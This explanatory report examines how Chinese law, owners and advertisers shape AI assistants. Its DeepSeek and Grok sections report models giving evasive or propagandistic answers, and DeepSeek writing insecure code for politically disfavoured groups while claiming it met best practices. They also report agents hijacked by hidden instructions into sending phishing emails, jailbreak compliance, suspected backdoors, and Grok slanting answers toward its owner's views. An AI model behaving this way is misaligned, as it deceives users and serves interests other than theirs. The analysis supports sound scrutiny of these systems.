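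Critics often conflate four claims about DeepSeek: that Chinese law controls what its models write, that the models promote the Communist Party's views, that they write less secure code for groups the Party dislikes, and that the app exposes users' data to the Chinese state. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and running the model in-house deals with only part of the problem.

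### What Chinese law requires

China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, restrict content as well as the handling of users' data. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The CAC counted 238 services that completed this process in 2024.

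*Guided Intelligence*, a paper by Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project, a research group, describes the process in more detail. A company has to submit its rules for vetting training data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model cut an answer short. CAC staff reportedly run extensive tests of their own. In May 2025 a standards committee under the CAC published 31 criteria for a model's outputs. A set of sample test questions, apparently from the same committee, treats promoting democracy in Taiwan through social media as a threat to national unity.

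The CAC also checks services after release. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

It is hard to say how much of a model's behaviour these duties explain. One of the Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, a version of ChatGLM, was released before the Measures took effect. It refused 10% of their political questions in Chinese, while the three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. This is consistent with the law having made models more restrictive, but Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

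The Measures don't apply abroad, so a European agency doesn't have to censor a copy it has downloaded. But a developer that trains one model for both China and abroad also exports any restrictions it trained into the weights. The law is public, but companies keep their keyword lists and security assessments private, so foreign buyers have to test the model to find out which subjects it avoids.

### How often the models follow the Party line

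In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the political part of the evaluation used 190 open-ended questions, in English and Chinese, about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 matched Chinese Communist Party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models.

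In its summary, CAISI said that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the US models did. This is a big difference, but V3.1 usually didn't echo these narratives on this measure, even in Chinese.

In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. It matched about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of R1-0528, a revised R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores can't be compared with the September ones. An agency that tests Kimi only in English could miss most of the talking points that Chinese-speaking users will see.

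CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the September results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. That evaluation covered only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether V4's political answers had changed.

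*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily 19 models comply with political requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, even though the claims appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the requests critical of China than for the benign ones. Ten of the models showed a drop of less than 10 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China than with the benign ones.

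Academic studies found larger gaps than CAISI did. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. Completely inaccurate responses left out the key facts or got them wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

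Much of the gap between the studies' results probably comes from what they measured. CAISI's score measures agreement with Party talking points, while Pan and Xu counted refusals and missing facts. They also chose many of their topics because China was known to censor them. Pan and Xu's results matter even to an office that never asks about dissidents. DeepSeek also refused to give them travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

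*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse political questions simply because they are cautious about politics. Each request asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and only the names of the cities and the government changed between versions. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek, refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but not in a Chinese one.

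The Chinese models also refused requests that involved organising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%), even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found that Chinese censors also worry more about collective action than about criticism. This similarity suggests that the models' restrictions follow the state's priorities, but it doesn't prove that the law caused them. US models showed a weaker version of both patterns, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

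Counting refusals can also miss a lot of censorship. When Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A user who gets such an answer may not realise that the model has withheld anything.

The influence can extend to other countries' affairs. The think tank CEPA describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, asked about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, added unprompted that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". In another audit, using seven questions about the war, DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin talking points in several of its Russian answers. Those answers may reflect the Russian text it was trained on rather than any instruction from Beijing. The Pravda network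 may be trying to influence models through such text.

### Restrictions in the app and in the weights

DeepSeek's app has filters that run on the company's servers. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), these filters monitor prompts and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a response on a subject such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They don't apply when someone runs the downloaded weights on other machines, so early users could easily have assumed that only the app was censored.

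The API seems to have both kinds of restriction. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics linked to articles that China had censored. DeepSeek's API blocked four topics with an error message and returned nothing for another eight, a total of 1.9%. For another 72 topics, or 11.1%, the model named the topic in its reasoning, but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. None of this happened with 20 topics chosen for comparison. The error messages must have come from software around the model. The model itself could have left out the keywords, but a test through DeepSeek's own API can't show whether it did.

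For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but three other companies' models had not flagged as unsafe. The censorship persisted when R1 ran locally, so at least part of it is in the weights. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard answer praising China or repeating the official position, instead of refusing. The collection includes only prompts that R1 censored, so it can't be used to measure how common the censorship is.

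Two smaller tests found similar answers. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers found propaganda framing in 78% of R1's Chinese answers to 32 sensitive questions. In a test about Taiwan's sovereignty in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, while the earlier DeepSeek Chat scored 5 in Chinese. R1's written reasoning for the Taiwan questions included a reminder to convey Beijing's "One China principle" accurately.

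But the restrictions in the weights are not absolute. In the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025), a researcher asked R1 for the probability that China would invade Taiwan and win, instead of asking whether it would invade. R1 replied that an invasion was possible but unlikely, and that China might lose. Liu, Yu and colleagues used software to reword requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and eventually got answers to 74.5% of them. A determined researcher can therefore often get the information, but someone who asks once and receives a confident answer has no reason to try again.

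### Less secure code after political words

Political restrictions might also affect work unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It ran R1 from downloaded weights, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the result. CrowdStrike gave R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

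R1 produced programs with security vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

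Some of the flaws were serious. R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet with passwords directly in the code, and assured the user that the software followed PayPal's best practices. It also built a website for a Uyghur group with an administrator's page that anyone could open. CrowdStrike asked for the Uyghur website several times, and every version had severe flaws, while the websites R1 wrote for a football fan club had much milder ones.

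DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It sometimes planned the whole program in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. Since no outside filter was present, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly changes how it behaves elsewhere. Training that favours the Party may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may have made its work worse in general. CrowdStrike stresses that it lacks the information to confirm this. The news site VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation, which suggests an intent that the experiment didn't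 test for.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times for each combination of phrases, so 27.2% means about 68 of 250 programs were flawed, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 combinations, one or two gaps of that size could arise by chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the significant results included several groups and places that Beijing considers sensitive, but CrowdStrike gives the exact rate for only one combination. CrowdStrike also used another AI model to rate the code, and its ratings matched a human's on about 91% of 85 samples. The report doesn't say whether that model's input included the political phrases, which might have influenced its ratings.

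No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest later study, *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), tested whether mentioning an industry such as energy or health care changes the security of code, and found no significant effect. So if R1 does write worse code for Tibet, the cause is probably something more specific than extra context in the prompt. But *SecDrift* didn't test political words, and R1 produced code for only 43% of its prompts, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts CrowdStrike's.

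CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from alarming findings about AI tools. An agency can check this finding fairly easily by giving a model the same programming task with and without the name of the group the code is for, then comparing the code.

### Where the app's data goes

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which was set up to counter the Chinese Communist Party, says that the DeepSeek app sends users' data to China. DeepSeek's own privacy policy says that it stores the data there, which puts it within reach of Chinese law. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The 2021 Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations.

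These laws let the state get the data, but they aren't evidence that it has asked DeepSeek for anyone's chats. American companies can face legal demands too, as OpenAI did when a court ordered it to keep ChatGPT logs, but that order came out of a public lawsuit and OpenAI could contest it. A foreign agency would probably never learn of a demand from Chinese intelligence to DeepSeek.

The open database that Wiz Research found in January 2025 is a different kind of risk from state access, because anyone could read users' chats. VentureBeat also mentions flaws that the security company NowSecure found in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Poor security doesn't prove that a state is spying, but a foreign intelligence service or a criminal could exploit it.

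### Running the weights locally

An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek, so its files aren't exposed to Chinese data laws or the company's careless storage. It also avoids the app's filters. Some governments have banned only the app, which removes the same risks. An outside host is less certain to protect the agency's data, since some hosts passed requests for MiniMax's models on to MiniMax.

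Running DeepSeek locally does not remove the political answers that Naseh and colleagues found or any effect on code, because both come from the weights. It also does not fix the model's weak resistance to attack. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the US models.

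For a benefits office, this may matter more than the answers about Taiwan. Running R1 in-house would keep claimants' files from DeepSeek, but an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter would be more likely to take control of the assistant. The office would need to strictly limit what the assistant can open and send. CAISI's figures are for models from 2025, so a buyer considering a newer one should test it.

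US officials also fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors for stealing data. Nobody has produced solid evidence of this, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). Running the weights locally would not remove a backdoor, but blocking the model's internet access would make it much harder for the backdoor to send anything out.

### Retraining to remove the censorship

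Anyone who has the weights can also change them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions that the original censored. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes the general method, which is to train R1 further on factual answers to those questions. The retrained versions refused less often and kept their reasoning ability. Other developers found and removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship, with similar results.

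A model that refuses fewer questions can still give inaccurate answers. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) reports that an "uncensored" R1 still said that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times". The accuracy of the answers probably depends on how the developer modified the model. Some developers only suppress its tendency to refuse, which lets it write whatever it had already learned, including the Chinese government's account. Training it on better answers can replace that account, but only on subjects the developer thought to include.

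Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of which had built theirs on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese narratives. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often users would get such answers. It was funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns.

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, got a more hopeful result from distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. It distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash and expected the new model to inherit some of the original's censorship, but Albergotti reports that it did not. The DeepSeek model's answer to a question about detention camps for Uyghurs was that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model's answer was that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

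CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from four American developers judged the answers. The study covers only one original and one copy, and CTGT doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over. CrowdStrike found the opposite with a smaller model distilled from R1, which often showed even more extreme biases in its code than R1 did. One possible reason is that CTGT's model, which was designed for financial work, learned from few of DeepSeek's political answers. CTGT makes its money from distilled models, although it says the ones it sells don't use Chinese models.

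Defenders of open-weight models see such results as a reason not to ban them. "These are raw materials. It's software," said Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple. They have a point, because buyers can't inspect a closed model's weights or retrain it if they dislike its answers. DeepSeek did not respond when Albergotti asked for comment.

Albergotti acknowledges that if developers can easily strip out political censorship, they can also strip out safeguards against hacking or violence. An agency that uses someone else's "uncensored" version should check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

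Agencies may also be using a Chinese model without knowing it. Colville and colleagues point out that the licences often don't require a company to say which model it built its product on. The coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for using Moonshot's Kimi as the base of its own model. A public body can ask each supplier which base model it uses and who retrained it. It can then test the product with questions from its own work, in every language its users speak, and look for missing facts as well as refusals.

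## An owner's influence on a model: Grok

A state can influence a model through law, but a company's owner only has to ask the staff for a change. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can see its mistakes. Musk has for years criticised rival chatbots as "woke" and promotes Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative.

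Most of the known changes to Grok were edits to its system prompt, and such an edit can affect every conversation almost immediately.

### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that in February 2025 an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of an instruction in Grok 3's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users could find the instruction because xAI deliberately let them see Grok's prompts.

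Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line as soon as users complained, which Babuschkin thought showed that the system was working. Openness exposed the change, but only after a single employee had altered what Grok could tell all its users about the company's owner.

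In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, was born in South Africa and often makes similar claims. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots usually vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that somebody had written the response into its instructions, according to The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied* (2025).

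When users asked Grok for an explanation, it said its "creators at xAI" had told it to address the subject, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. Chatbots often invent such explanations, so this was weak evidence by itself. But xAI then confirmed that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. *Manipulation of the system prompt*, from heise online, reports that the company fixed the problem within a few hours but did not explain how one person could have had so much access. xAI later blamed the same change for an answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* recounts.

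The May change was easy to notice because it affected replies to unrelated posts, such as Golbeck's dog photo. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, many users might have taken the slanted answers for the model's normal view.

### Changes that followed Musk's complaints

Musk has also publicly promised to change answers he dislikes. When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his preoccupations, according to New England Public Media (2025).

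In June 2025, Elon Musk objected to an answer about political violence and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". By 6 July, xAI had told the model to give "politically incorrect" answers. It also told the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Fortune (2025) describes an answer from this period in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

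Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt, but on 15 July the company again allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

xAI blamed the prompt for the antisemitic posts. The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that this was the whole explanation, because small prompt changes don't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, xAI's training had also left Grok with weak safeguards, and withdrawing a few lines would not have fixed those.

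### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and the Palestinians concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

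In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes reproducing the behaviour on the first attempt. Willison asked which side Grok supported and requested a one-word answer. The reasoning shown in the app included a search of X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and Grok answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that other users saw similar searches for questions on abortion, immigration and free speech, but not for one about the best type of mango.

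The behaviour varied. For another user who asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

Neither the system prompt that Grok showed Willison nor its search instructions mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. On 15 July, less than a week after the behaviour became public, xAI gave much the same explanation and added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

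The explanation fits the difference that the word "one" made. But outsiders could not examine Grok 4's training, so they could not rule out that xAI had encouraged the habit there, deliberately or by accident.

The behavior matters even if nobody intended it, because users still get answers shaped by the owner's opinions. If the explanation is right, there was no order for an employee to report and no suspicious edit for a reviewer to reject. Musk could also influence some answers by posting on X, without asking xAI to do anything.

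An accidental habit of looking up Musk's views would not count as a secret loyalty, but an agency would still have reason to worry. Musk also runs companies that sell electric cars and satellite internet, and an official might ask Grok for advice on subsidies or contracts for either. The published examples concern political controversies and don't show that Grok would look up Musk's views on a purchase.

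The official might not see the search either. Developers who used Grok 4 through its API could not see the model's reasoning, according to Willison's *13 posts tagged “xai”*. An agency's own application could therefore have shown the answer without the reasoning that exposed the search in xAI's app. xAI's fix was also only a line in its own prompt, so an application with a different prompt might not have had the same protection.

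### Later episodes

In November 2025 Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, describing him in posts on X as fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. A couple of days' worth of posts then started disappearing, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", which means wording questions to provoke a bad answer. Some users probably did this once the joke had spread, but many of the questions were open-ended, as The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* points out. The cause could have been the prompt, the training or another inference about who owned xAI, and the posts alone can't show which.

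In July 2026, users discovered that xAI's coding tool could upload the whole folder they ran it in to xAI's cloud storage. One user reported that it had uploaded their login keys, a password database, documents and photos. The cause was ordinary software and its default settings, so users could not have learned of the risk from Grok's political instructions.

xAI disabled the uploads after the complaints, and Musk promised to delete all the data. The company said it had respected the choice of anyone who had switched uploading off. It also published the tool's code, where Willison found remnants of the upload system that appeared to be disabled. Published code lets outsiders check what the tool sends, but they still have to trust xAI to delete what it had already received.

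### How far the answers moved

The New York Times tried to measure the effect of the prompt changes in 2025. Its reporters took 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They put these to Grok through its API with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, which let them compare past versions months later.

With the 16 May prompt, Grok gave no answer when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok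 chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral.

The Times also tested a business version of Grok that lacked xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant in the public version. The leftward movement, which Musk presumably did not want, shows that the prompts were an imprecise tool.

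The comparison has limits. The reporters examined thousands of answers, which reduces the effect of chance, but 41 questions cover only a small part of politics. The method recreates Grok's past behaviour only if the old prompts are complete and the rest of the system has stayed the same. A survey of political opinions can measure whether Grok moved to the right, but not whether it became less accurate.

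Tests from 2026 have had mixed results. The company Vetto tested whether models stayed neutral through conversations of 26 to 30 messages in 54 scenarios. Another AI model played the user, and four models judged the results. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of single attempts, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. Vetto acknowledges that judges can have political biases.

The research team Convovo got a much more partisan result from a newer version, Grok 4.7, by demanding a choice. On 21 October 2026, it asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US elections, repeating each question three times. The models could search the web, and the prompt told them not to avoid naming a candidate.

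林承志 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the results from Convovo's public data:

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Answers choosing a Democrat or Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Share of those choosing the party it favoured | 91.7% Republican | 97.4% Democratic |

GPT's answers were even more one-sided than Grok's, so a lopsided score alone doesn't show that an owner ordered it. The score could also come from the training text, the search results or the pressure to choose. When Convovo switched off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so the test can't show which one made Grok refuse.

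The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps also refused to answer Convovo's question, so someone testing only the apps would have missed the partisan answers that another company's product might give through the API.

### Publishing prompts, reviewing changes and watching for trouble

After the May incident, xAI promised three remedies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. It would have a team watch around the clock for bad answers.

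Publishing the prompts makes it easier to connect a change in answers to a change in instructions. It also reveals instructions that users may not be able to detect from the answers. One of the July prompts, for example, told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased and added that there was "no need to repeat this to the user".

But xAI updated the public copy by hand, and it was incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on wording that was missing from the published history. He recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Attestation that covered the prompt would also let customers check that the published text is the one in use.

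Even a complete prompt can't show what a model learned in training. Grok 4's prompt did not mention Musk, yet the model searched for his views. A prompt also doesn't show which pages a search will return, or how the model will interpret a vague instruction such as "politically incorrect". xAI's published prompts are for the chat assistant and the bot on X, so a version sold to an agency may have different instructions.

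Reviewing changes before they took effect would have helped with the February and May edits if nobody could bypass the review. It offers less protection from an owner, because a reviewer who works for Musk can stop a junior employee from inserting Musk's opinions but would find it harder to refuse a change Musk wants. A reviewer outside the owner's control, or a customer's right to reject an update, would be a better safeguard.

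Round-the-clock monitoring can limit how long an obvious failure lasts, but it evidently did not prevent the antisemitic posts, which appeared less than two months after xAI promised it. Staff watching for outrageous answers are also unlikely to notice a small shift in what Grok says about taxes, because each answer may look reasonable on its own. To find such a shift, the team would have to ask Grok the same questions before and after every update, much as the Times did.

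### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's broader Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under these rules, models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

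Such a document can set a standard for behaviour that comes from training, which a system prompt cannot do. For example, a public rule against favouring the developer's owner would have made Grok 4's searches a clear breach from the first day.

The rules still describe what a developer wants, not what the model does. In October, OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance because it wants more capable models to use judgement. That may produce better answers in unfamiliar situations, but testing whether a model shows "care" is harder than testing whether it follows a specific rule. Agencies therefore need test results as well as the document.

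### Grok in the US government

US government bodies adopted Grok while these problems were still appearing. In July 2025, within days of the antisemitic posts, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, offered Grok for 42 cents per agency. In December the Defense Department announced that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff.

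The consumer group Public Citizen and its allies asked the White House budget office in August 2025 to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that its record was incompatible with the administration's own demand for neutral AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's contract in September. Willison had made a more practical objection in July, telling the Associated Press that people buying software "don't want surprises", as quoted in *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions* (Willison, 2025).

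The General Services Administration said its deal would widen agencies' access to advanced AI. The Pentagon's four contracts also gave the department alternatives to Grok. Defenders could add that agencies don't have to use the version on X, and that the Times found the version without xAI's editorial prompts fairly neutral.

That last argument is a good reason not to judge a government product by Grok's posts on X. But the product could still carry influence from the model itself, and Convovo got its partisan answers through the API. An agency could write its own system prompt, require notice before xAI changes the model, and ask the same set of questions after each update. Those questions should cover Musk's companies as well as party politics, since a federal agency may regulate or buy from one of those companies.

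## Advertisers and investors: ads in ChatGPT and stakes in AI companies

Unlike Elon Musk at xAI, advertisers and most investors can influence an assistant only if the company that makes it lets them. The company may be tempted to, because it needs their money.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

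### How ChatGPT selects an ad

ChatGPT shows labeled ads below its answers to adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. Since October, OpenAI has also been testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts have no ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, so an official using an agency's paid account shouldn't see any. But many citizens ask the free version about benefits, visas or legal problems.

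Suppose a benefit claimant asks ChatGPT how to manage until the next payment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), an advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for ads that might fit. A language model selects candidates, and other software checks their relevance, OpenAI's policies and each advertiser's budget. An auction then decides which ad appears and what it costs. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) adds that the auction takes relevance into account, so the highest bidder doesn't always win.

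The ad system always uses the current conversation, including what the claimant has just typed, even if personalisation is off. If the claimant has left personalisation on, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories and reactions to earlier ads. Free users can turn ads off completely, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features.

OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never the chats. But a click can still hint at what a user was chatting about, because advertisers can describe the kind of conversation they want to appear in. A lender that asked for conversations about debt can guess that someone who clicked its ad was probably discussing debt.

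OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, and doesn't accept political ads. Its published examples of sensitive topics don't include money trouble, and some financial companies can advertise if they meet its criteria. A broader safeguard might protect the claimant. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as keeping ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts, but whether it applies depends on how OpenAI's software classifies the conversation.

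### Checking that ads don't affect answers

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out a rule before the ads launched: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company says it runs the ads on separate models and code. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad below its answer.

If the system works as described, advertisers cannot alter an answer. The separation doesn't stop OpenAI itself from training ChatGPT to mention advertisers' products or steer people towards profitable subjects. That would break the company's own rule, and there is no good public evidence that it has happened.

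Outsiders can't check very well whether advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* points out that OpenAI's own system decides where each ad appears, and OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* forbid advertisers to reverse engineer it. OpenAI is developing trials with two measurement companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, but these concern whether a conversation is suitable for a brand's ad, not whether advertising has changed the answer.

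In March, OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertisers, because people don't lose trust over an influence they haven't noticed.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive reports in *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* that the average number of citations in a ChatGPT answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4 in December 2025, and that the brands it tracked appeared more often. Seer concludes that OpenAI was preparing for ads, but an ordinary update to the model or its search tool could have produced the same data.

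A better test would be to ask free and paid accounts the same questions many times and compare how often advertisers' products come up. This could reveal a bias that exists only in the free version, but not one that OpenAI had trained into a model used on every plan. To detect that, researchers would also have to compare answers from before and after a company started advertising.

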